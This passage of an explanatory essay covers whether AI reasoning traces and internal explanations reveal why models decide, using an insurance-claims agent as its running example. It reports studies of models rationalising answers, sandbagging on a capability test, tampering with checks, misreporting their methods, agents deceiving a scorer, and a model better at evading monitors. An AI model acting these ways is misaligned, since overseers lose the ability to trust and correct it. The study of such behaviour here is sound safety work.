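A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards yes and a negative one towards no. Pushing the model this way often reversed answers it had previously got right. Pushing equally hard in an unrelated direction also reversed some answers, because a badly disrupted model starts to guess, but it was less effective in every case.

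Steering changed the traces along with the answers. One model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi to be implausible, but under steering it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and used this to support the opposite answer. In other cases, the models stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports a similar result in three model families. Its method finds a signal for whether each option is correct in the tokens around the end of that option. Steering this signal led models to invent reasoning for the option the researchers had picked.

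These experiments give the clearest evidence that a model can write a rationalisation for an answer that something else has determined, but they show less about ordinary runs. Cox and colleagues steered the model throughout the trace, so their results don't prove that the model's state before the first word determined the answer by itself. In a model trained for extended reasoning, steering in either direction seldom changed the answers on any task. The findings for small models on short yes-or-no questions may therefore not apply to the models that run most agents.

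### Whether a flawed trace can still be informative

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude from failures like these that a reasoning trace is not in itself an explanation of how a model reached its answer. METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that traces can still tell readers a great deal, especially on hard tasks.

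One argument for faithfulness is that a model can't easily fake reasoning it needs to solve a hard task. If it can answer in one step, the trace may contribute nothing to the answer, but if it has to build on intermediate results, it can store them in the trace. The results from Cox and colleagues support this. On logical deduction, writing a trace raised the larger Gemma model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, and the answer was harder to predict in advance. On anachronisms, the trace raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and the answer was almost perfectly predictable. The second steering study also found that rationalisation was less common in questions that required step-by-step mathematics.

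A task's difficulty doesn't fully protect against unfaithful reasoning. Kang and colleagues point out that a hard task consists of many easy steps, and a model might complete any of them without relying on what it writes. The Putnam problems were also hard, yet some models skipped the difficult part and claimed to have done it.

The larger weakness of METR's argument for someone in the claimant's position is that bias doesn't require difficult reasoning. An agent may have to write out several steps to establish whether a policy covers a burst pipe, and the trace of those steps may be quite reliable. But her postcode could bias the agent slightly against her claim without any written steps. Barez and colleagues are therefore right that her insurer can't treat the trace as a full account of the decision. METR's argument is stronger for long plans, such as the agents' attempts to deceive a scorer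 that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Arcuschin and colleagues take a position between the two. They recommend using traces to find bad reasoning and discount the answers that depend on it, but not to certify that an answer is sound. They also mention an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, who thinks critics exaggerate the problem because other methods of explaining models have similar trouble with faithfulness and give less expressive explanations. That is a reasonable defence of reading traces, though it doesn't make an individual trace any more accurate.

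Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests the two properties in its title separately. Its faithfulness test is the prediction test described earlier for self-reports, applied here to traces. Its monitorability test measures whether a reader who sees only the trace can detect that a planted influence changed the answer. A trace could do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, it could reveal a planted bias but be a poor guide to how the model would handle other changes.

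### Training models to disclose more

Training can change how often models disclose the cues that influence them. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a method called verbalization fine-tuning, which trains models to mention these cues and reduced undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%. Other researchers trained a model to give consistent answers whether or not one kind of bias was present, and the model also became more resistant to eight kinds that were not in the training.

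An insurer would still need to test for the influence it cares about, such as postcodes. A model might learn to mention professors and answer keys, because those appear in the training examples, but still omit postcodes. As with reports of injected thoughts, the test also needs controls, which here are files where the postcode made no difference. Without them, an agent that cited the postcode in every trace would get a perfect score.

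### Which models the results cover

The most recent models with disclosure rates from these experiments are the open-weight ones in Young's study, some of which came out in early 2026. Their results are a poor guide to newer models, even those from the same company. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale disclosed cues about 15 percentage points more often than the older R1, and Qwen3.5-27B did so 12 points more often than the older QwQ-32B. AI2's two OLMo models differed by 24 points.

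Outsiders can't run these tests on every model. Arcuschin and colleagues left out OpenAI's commercial reasoning models because the company doesn't publish their traces. An insurer that rents such a model could still rerun claims with other postcodes. But if its supplier provides only a summary of the reasoning, and the summary doesn't mention the postcode, the insurer can't tell whether the full trace did.

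## Whether reasoning traces are still good enough to monitor

An agent's reasoning traces can be useful to an insurer even if they leave out some causes of the agent's decisions, because the insurer may only want a warning. Suppose a claimant hides a sentence in a repair estimate telling any AI system to pay at once, and the agent writes that it will approve the claim because of an instruction in the estimate. Anyone who reads that trace in time can stop the payment. Nobody could read the traces of a million claims a year, so organisations use a monitor, usually a second language model, to flag suspicious traces so that a person can check them or software can block the agent's action.

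*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a particular property of an agent's actions, such as whether they are harmful. This depends on the monitor as well as the agent, since a truthful trace in French is useless to a monitor that doesn't understand French. The trace doesn't have to be faithful, because an agent might invent its reasons for choosing one repair firm over another and still reveal that it is about to send the firm a customer's bank details.

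### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, argues that hard tasks force current models to put some of their reasoning into text. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, in which information moves only upwards through the layers, even when later tokens use numbers computed for earlier ones. The model can return a result from the top layer to the bottom for more work only by writing a token.

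A model with 60 layers can do only 60 layers' worth of consecutive steps before it has to write something down, much as a person doing long multiplication can go only so far before noting a subtotal. People can usually read these notes because the model learned to use words by predicting human writing.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning and tasks where it only tends to write it out. If the claims agent were slightly biased against claims from one postcode, for instance, it would mention this only out of habit. Monitoring is less reliable when it depends on habit rather than need, because a change in training could remove the habit.

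Even when a model has to write out its reasoning to complete a task, the trace may contain only the innocent part. Some harmful actions, such as deleting a database with one command, also need very little reasoning. As models become able to do more reasoning between tokens, fewer tasks will require a trace.

Training can also weaken the case for monitoring traces. If developers reward only correct answers, nothing in the reward keeps the trace readable, and it may drift into a private shorthand. If they reward traces that look harmless, the model may learn to leave out whatever looks bad. Rewarding attractive final answers might have a similar effect, since the same weights produce both the answer and the trace. Developers could also change the transformer so that it feeds intermediate results back into its first layer as numbers, without turning them into text.

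### Measuring how much a model can do without writing

That last possibility would allow much more opaque reasoning, which takes place in a model's internal numerical states. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much of this reasoning a model's design allows. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step, such as a written one. It counts only operations that must happen one after another, so a billion operations done in parallel add no more depth than one.

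The result depends on what counts as interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a standard for this. Roughly, a step counts if its output is text, if the model first learned to produce such output by imitating human material, and if developers haven't since altered the model to use the tokens as a code for something else. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where they work, estimates the depth of a standard transformer as

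$$D \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 h \rceil + \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 17\bigr)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $h$ is how many numbers represent each token, and $n$ is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose a model has 60 layers and 8,192 numbers per token, and the text is 131,072 tokens long. The two logarithms are 13 and 17, so the depth is $60 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 5{,}160$. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60. If the model ran through all its layers four times before writing each token, the depth would be 20,640. If it fed its numerical states back to the bottom layer 1,000 times without writing anything, the depth would be about 5 million.

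Redwood Research finds that no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly in recent years because developers have improved reasoning mostly by letting models write more. Engineers can calculate depth before training, so a company could consider it when choosing a design.

But depth only shows how much opaque reasoning a model's design permits, and the model may do much less. Ordinary training does not change depth either, so a model that learned to write unreadable traces would have the same depth as before. Redwood Research acknowledges that its definition overstates the depth of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by counting long chains of operations that involve very little computation. Developers therefore still need to test what a monitor can learn from the traces a model writes.

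### Three ways to test a monitor

To test a monitor, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. Guan and colleagues use three kinds, one of which is the intervention test. They change something in the model's input, measure whether its behaviour changes, and check whether the monitor can detect the influence. Some of these tests plant a cue in the input. In another, they gave a model a cybersecurity question and told it that it would not be deployed if it turned out to have advanced knowledge. One trace included the words "So choose C to be wrong."

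A process test uses a problem with only a few routes to the right answer. For example, if a maths problem requires a particular theorem, a model that solves it must have used the theorem, and the monitor should find signs of this. In an outcome-property test, researchers can tell from the result whether the model did something specific. If a coding task is impossible but the model's program passes all the checks, the model must have tampered with them.

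Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate, the share of real cases it flags, by its true negative rate, the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that flags 80% of the runs in which an agent cheated and clears 95% of the honest ones scores 0.76. Flagging half of all runs at random would score 0.25, and flagging everything would score 0. Unlike ordinary accuracy, the score doesn't change just because a model cheats more often, so researchers can use it to compare models.

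Monitors that saw only the traces did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and those that saw everything generally did best. Longer traces were usually easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, had not materially reduced monitorability in the models they studied. They also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could match a larger one reasoning briefly while being easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way costs more, and they call this kind of sacrifice a "monitorability tax". An insurer could choose to accept the extra cost, because users can often set how long a model reasons.

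### What the scores leave out

An insurer can't tell from a high score how many false alarms to expect. Suppose the monitor that scored 0.76 reads the traces of a million claims, and the agent has obeyed a hidden instruction in 100 of them. It will catch about 80 of these but also flag about 50,000 harmless claims, or 625 for each real case it catches. The monitor can still be useful if the response to a flag is cheap, such as having the model generate its output again, as Korbak and colleagues suggest. This costs far less than having a person investigate.

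More basically, Redwood Research objects that it is unclear how to measure monitorability at all. The result depends on which tasks researchers choose and how hard they try to get the model to conceal things. A model that is easy to monitor when it cheats on coding tests might be hard to monitor when it favours some customers over others.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how a monitorability score can mislead. On a test of whether agents ask for consent before acting, Astra appeared easier to monitor from its actions than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI examined the runs and found that the difference came mostly from two cases in which the monitor had misjudged Sol, so it did not count the higher score as a real improvement.

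### A better-behaved model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning it is more likely to act within the limits people set, but also harder to monitor. The system card gives figures for both claims.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
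| Runs in those tasks whose traces showed awareness of being tested | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Success at following instructions about how to write the trace, for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without a trace | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

For the coding tasks, OpenAI took real requests its employees had made to its coding agent and had each model continue the work, while another language model simulated the replies from tools. A monitor then rated any misbehaviour, flagging it as serious if a reasonable user would strongly object, for example to the agent deleting stored data without asking.

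These flags cover only the misbehaviour that a monitor caught. Astra's figure of 34 is 47% of Sol's 73, so the improvement would disappear entirely only if the monitor caught less than half as large a share of Astra's serious misbehaviour as of Sol's. This seems unlikely for something as visible as deleting data, especially as monitors that saw only actions generally did better with Astra than with Sol. It is harder to rule out for subtle misbehaviour.

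OpenAI also excluded tasks in which either model's trace showed awareness of being tested, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. But this check relies on the trace, so it can't exclude cases where Astra recognised a test without mentioning it there.

Astra was less monitorable than Sol at most trace lengths, mainly because it wrote shorter traces that often omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needed, and some were empty. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer traces, but it remained in two tests, one on destructive actions and the other on health questions that came with a patient's opinion. OpenAI found that the planted influence shifted Astra's answers while the trace gave a seemingly independent reason. The insurance claimant similarly suspects that her missing invoice was not the real reason for the agent's decision.

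In the health test, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better with Astra. An organisation therefore can't assume that a model with less informative traces is harder to monitor in every way.

Shorter traces are partly a sign of greater ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on competition maths problems without letting them write any reasoning, and Astra could manage problems more than eight times as long as Sol could. AISI warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result. It also found that Astra's traces were generally understandable but more compressed, with more unclear phrases.

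The increase in control over the trace matters because a model that can write its reasoning as instructed might also be able to keep things out of it. In adversarial tests, Astra was better than Sol at evading monitors, though OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text. This supports Korbak and colleagues' argument that reasoning a model has to write down is harder to conceal, but Astra has to write down less of its reasoning.

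OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning trace grew particularly during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Guan and colleagues' reassuring result about such training is therefore a less useful guide to newer models. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but it is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the contents of Astra's traces directly.

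### The reports of a looped design

Two days before the release, The Information reported that part of Astra used "recurrent depth", a design also known as a looped transformer. Such a model passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains why this worries people. An intermediate result that would once have appeared in the trace as a sentence can remain a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers can't yet read reliably. "Neuralese" is a nickname for this internal language.

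A looped model can still write a trace, and a few loops per token are very different from thousands of rounds without any text. Some researchers were still alarmed. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, fearing that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

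OpenAI has confirmed little about the design. Kahn reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and promised more details later. In the system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the increase in Astra's control over its trace. That statement doesn't cover the increase in what Astra can do without a trace, although OpenAI found that the two increases were correlated. Redwood Research thinks the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it.

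Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested the effect of looping directly in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. They compared four loops with six and eight in two small ByteDance models that let researchers choose the number of loops. Under stress tests, monitorability fell with more loops on three of eight tasks and showed no consistent decline on the other five. They also found no sign that looped models were systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

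The larger of the two ByteDance models has only 2.6 billion weights, so these results are weak evidence about Astra. They do suggest that a model's total depth is more informative than whether it is looped. As Redwood Research points out, running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once. If OpenAI published Astra's depth, outsiders could judge how far it had departed from earlier designs.

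### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic have disclosed

Other developers report milder versions of the same problem. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews disclosures by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Google DeepMind calls monitoring its newest leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, "more challenging compared to past models", but describes the model's traces as legible, informative and "free of spontaneous obfuscation". After adjusting for trace length, the company found that Argon had no more control over its traces than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

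Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. It reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, when given the most effective prompt, had slightly more control over its reasoning traces than the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic also consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its models through automated audits, although Davies and Bearman note that this has been less of a problem in more powerful models.

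Nobody can use these statements to rank the three companies' models, because each company chose its own tests and definitions. Google DeepMind's finding about Argon shows that control over traces doesn't have to rise with every new generation.

### Who can read the traces

Most of this evidence comes from developers, who usually withhold raw traces from their customers. According to Davies and Bearman, developers do this because competitors could use the traces to train their own models, and because a trace may contain dangerous information that does not appear in the final answer.

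Korbak and colleagues also raise a safety concern about letting customers read every trace. An embarrassing or offensive trace could become a legal or reputational problem, which would put pressure on the developer to train the model to write traces that look safe. The public would then learn less from the traces, even though it could see more of them. They make no recommendation either way. Their concern is a good reason to be careful about publishing traces to everyone, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a few inspectors who keep what they read confidential.

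Some outsiders already have this kind of access. In a pilot assessment of the risks from advanced models, several developers gave METR the raw traces of their internal models. Google DeepMind says it may share traces when an evaluator has a specific need for them. But even specialists may get only partial access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's traces for two of its three days of testing. It had no access to Sol's traces, so it had to compare some of its results with results from the older GPT-5.5.

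Some customers receive summaries instead of raw traces, and even these can be missing. AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing when it ran Astra on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

An insurer that rents such a model therefore has to rely partly on the developer's monitor. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, including by customers, and its monitor has access to the full trace. OpenAI has said that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running. But the monitor looks for behaviour such as evading security controls or uploading private data. A withheld payment with a sensible reason looks like ordinary work, so the claimant can't count on OpenAI to notice that her postcode affected the decision.

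The insurer could monitor the agent's actions and final answers instead. OpenAI thinks this is enough to catch many highly destructive actions, but not subtle misconduct that resembles an honest mistake. To monitor traces itself, the insurer could run an open-weight model on its own computers and save everything the model writes, or negotiate for access to raw traces. It could also have the agent reason for longer. All of these options have drawbacks, and none would guarantee that the agent mentioned a postcode if the postcode could influence its decision without written reasoning.

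### What developers could be asked to publish

In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Davies and Bearman argue that developers should regularly publish evidence on five conditions that trace monitoring depends on. They chose the evidence from 21 candidates, scoring each for how informative, verifiable and practical it would be.

| Condition | How it can fail | What developers would provide |
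|---|---|---|
| The trace exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Reasoning moves into numerical states | Raw traces and design details for qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | The model drifts into shorthand | An average readability score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the actual reasoning | The model rationalises or encodes information in the text | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
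| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak or is misled | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes |
| The trace adds to what actions reveal | The trace becomes too poor to help | Monitoring results with and without traces |

They then checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. All three fully disclosed how much traces improve monitoring, but made only partial disclosures on the other four conditions. Davies and Bearman conclude that publishing the whole set is feasible, since at least one developer has reported each item. This is a little optimistic, because most of the items have been reported only in part. The first may be the most difficult, since details of a model's design are commercially sensitive and outsiders need raw traces to verify most of the rest.

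Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) puts more emphasis on design. It calls on companies to publish independently verified figures for opaque serial depth, let outside experts review their evidence on monitorability, and explain how they trade monitorability against performance. The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released products, so people could learn about a worrying design before a company committed to selling it. Verifiers wouldn't necessarily have to see the design, because they could interview employees and offer them a way to report false claims.

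The two proposals would work well together. Depth figures could give early warning of a change in design, while tests of traces could reveal problems that arise in training without changing depth. But neither would require a company to act on bad results. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI disclosed Astra's lower monitorability, drew considerable criticism, and released the model anyway. In the system card, OpenAI promised not to accept further losses of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well outside their training. The card does not specify the limit.

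## Explanations taken from inside the model

If the claimant's postcode affected the agent's decision without appearing in the reasoning trace, even a perfect monitor of traces would miss it. A mechanistic explanation could reveal it by describing the steps inside the model that led from her file to the decision to withhold payment.

### Finding features in a model's activations

Explanations taken from inside the model are based on its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed, activations change with every token. Single units respond to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has units and has to spread each concept across many of them.

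Sparse dictionary methods try to separate the concepts again. They search for a large collection of patterns, called features, a few of which add up to roughly the activations the model has at any given moment:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_i a_i \mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the pattern for feature $i$, and $a_i$ is how active that feature is. "Sparse" means nearly all the $a_i$ are zero. A training algorithm finds the patterns by reducing the error in this approximation while penalising the use of many features at once. The best-known method of this kind, the sparse autoencoder, rebuilds the activations at one point in the model.

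Researchers label a feature by reading passages in which it is strongly active. If the passages are all about Texas, they call it a "Texas" feature. The label is only their interpretation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues warn in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) that such labels are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature becomes active.

Even an accurate label for a feature doesn't explain a decision. A feature for the claimant's postcode would probably be active whenever the model processed her file, whether or not it affected the payment.

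### From features to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic use a transcoder to trace effects. A transcoder predicts the output of part of a layer from that part's input, so it can replace that part. It replaces the components that process information at a single token, but not the attention heads, which move information between tokens. In their version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

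Putting the transcoder into the original model produces a replacement model, a rough copy made partly of features that people can label. In tests on an 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's for 50% of prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts that the original got wrong and those on which it was very confident.

When researchers study a single prompt, they correct the copy so that its output exactly matches the original model's. They add error terms for the differences between the two models and fix the attention patterns at the original's values. The corrected copy may still compute that output differently from the original.

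They then draw an attribution graph of the copy's computation. Its points are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. Each arrow shows the direct effect of a source $s$ on a target $t$:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to the input that determines its activity. Suppose a "withhold payment" feature receives 1.5 from features for missing documents, 0.5 from a postcode feature and 0.2 from error terms. According to this graph, the postcode supplied about 23% of the input, and another 9% came from something nobody can interpret.

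Real graphs are much larger, with up to millions of arrows even for a short prompt. The researchers remove whatever has little effect on the output. This typically leaves a tenth as many points, and the graph then explains 20% less of the behaviour. They then group similar features by hand.

### What makes the explanation causal

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. In one example, the model named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

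Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested it by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, but the features for saying a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas features helped cause the original answer.

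Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results. They treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. Their technique keeps some activations fixed during an intervention, which guarantees part of the agreement between the graph and what happens inside the model.

Across many prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. But when they disturbed the copy and the original in the same way, their differences grew considerably from layer to layer.

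Other research groups have used different methods to find hidden intermediate steps. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which models worked out an unstated link in earlier layers and used it in later ones. It also reports that models often skip the link and rely on a learned association between the question and the answer. When researchers in one study removed questions that allowed such shortcuts, performance fell by nearly a factor of three.

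Interventions could also distinguish the two imaginary agents, which reruns can't do because both agents make the same decision on every file. One considers the invoice and the postcode together, while the other stops as soon as it finds the invoice missing. Suppressing the postcode features wouldn't change either agent's decision about the claimant, but it would weaken the features that lead to withholding payment in the first agent but not the second.

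### An addition problem with a false explanation

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "95" when Lindsey and colleagues asked it for 36 + 59. The graph showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other worked out the exact last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and leads to an answer ending in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95.

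When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They found the same features active in this conversation as in the bare arithmetic problem, and no sign of carrying. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but developed its method of adding during training without anyone describing that method.

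The explanation is plausible and describes a method that would have given the right answer, so a user checking the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. It is a clear example of an unfaithful self-report because the researchers have evidence of the method the model actually used and don't have to infer it from changes in the model's answers.

The last-digit feature was also active in unexpected places, such as academic citations. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So the mechanism they found in a simple sum also operates in text that doesn't look like arithmetic.

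### Working backwards from the user's answer

In the second case, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had done the calculation by hand and got 4. The model cannot directly calculate such a cosine, but it wrote in its reasoning trace that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4.

The graph showed that the 0.8 came from the user's suggested answer. Features for the 4 in that answer and for the coming multiplication by 5 led to a feature for 4 divided by 5, which led to the 0.8. Suppressing any of these groups of features made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model consistently wrote a trace that ended with the new one.

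They compared this with two other cases. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the root of 64, and it still reached the right answer when the user suggested a wrong one. When asked for the cosine without a hint, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of any calculation in the graph, so the model was probably guessing. They call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making a claim without regard for whether it is true. But they acknowledge that their method may have missed some calculation.

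Experiments with planted cues can show that a hint changed an answer and that the trace didn't mention it. The graph adds an account of how the hint entered the calculation. It doesn't explain why the model used the hint, because that depends on attention, which the method leaves unexplained. The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find. An auditor looking for an unknown influence in a claim file would have a much harder job.

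### How often circuit tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they think that even in these examples they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the research for general readers, acknowledges that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

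Two scores roughly measure how much a graph leaves out. In a representative graph from Ameisen and colleagues, features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the points that mattered, and error terms supplied the rest. But errors accumulate along a path, so only 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt without passing through an error term. The method can fail completely on unusual text. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals, nearly all the points at the disguised tokens were error terms.

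Attention is also hard to explain with these graphs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, it picked option B, 1945. The graph showed little more than that B was marked as the correct option inside the model. It didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. An agent choosing between "pay" and "withhold" after reading a long file may depend on attention in much the same way.

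The graphs also normally show only active features. Suppose the model has a feature that favours paying small claims quickly, and the claimant's postcode suppresses it. That feature could fully explain the decision and still be missing from the graph. Researchers can add an inactive feature if they suspect it matters, or compare two files to see which features are active in only one.

For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method in safety audits. They see "a very significant likelihood" that it would miss the computation that mattered, so an auditor who finds nothing should be only slightly reassured.

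### Translating activations into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its main tool, the Jacobian lens, lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

An older tool called the logit lens takes activations from the middle of a model and converts them to words as if they came from the last layer. This works poorly in earlier layers, which represent information differently. The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference by measuring how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the last layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

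$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

where $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $t'$ is that token or any later one. Multiplying activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual conversion to words gives the list. The averaging matters because it picks out what the model is generally ready to put into words, as opposed to what it happens to say in one context.

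The lens's lists of words could easily mislead people, so the researchers tested the lens in cases where they knew what the model should be representing. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out $3^2 - 2$. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although neither word appeared in the model's output. Without such instructions, the lens almost never showed the target words.

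The researchers also tested whether the patterns behind these words affected the model's answers. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider". Swapping the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

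The exchange might have changed the answer directly, because the "spider" pattern may already contain some information about the number 8. To check this, the researchers also exchanged the answers themselves and compared the two. Exchanging the intermediate concepts worked at an earlier stage of the computation, as expected if the model first identified the animal and then looked up how many legs it has.

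These tests are necessary because a tool that predicts a model's output can be useless for explaining it. Another method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the final output from earlier activations, and the researchers found that it tended to show the answer instead of the intermediate steps.

### What a list of words leaves out

The paper uses the term "J-space" for the activations that the lens can express in a few words. They account for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but they matter a great deal for some kinds of reasoning. When the researchers swapped only this part of a concept's representation, the model gave the expected new answer in 61% of trials. When they swapped only the rest, it gave that answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

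The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects invited responses from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory. Commenting on the findings is not the same as replicating them, but outsiders can examine the lens's results for open-source models on the website Neuronpedia.

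Anthropic writes in a summary that the J-space isn't involved in most of what a model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

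If training made the agent more suspicious of claims from the insurance claimant's district, that habit might work like the model's Spanish grammar and never appear in the list. Even if "postcode" did appear, the Spanish experiment shows that a word can be present without affecting the task. An investigator would have to change the word and see whether the decision changed.

The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify text and find answers in a passage, but under the heaviest suppression its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. On school mathematics problems, it did much better under suppression when it could write out its reasoning. The researchers think writing replaced some of the work the model would otherwise have done in the J-space. If so, tools like the Jacobian lens will become more important as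 models learn to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

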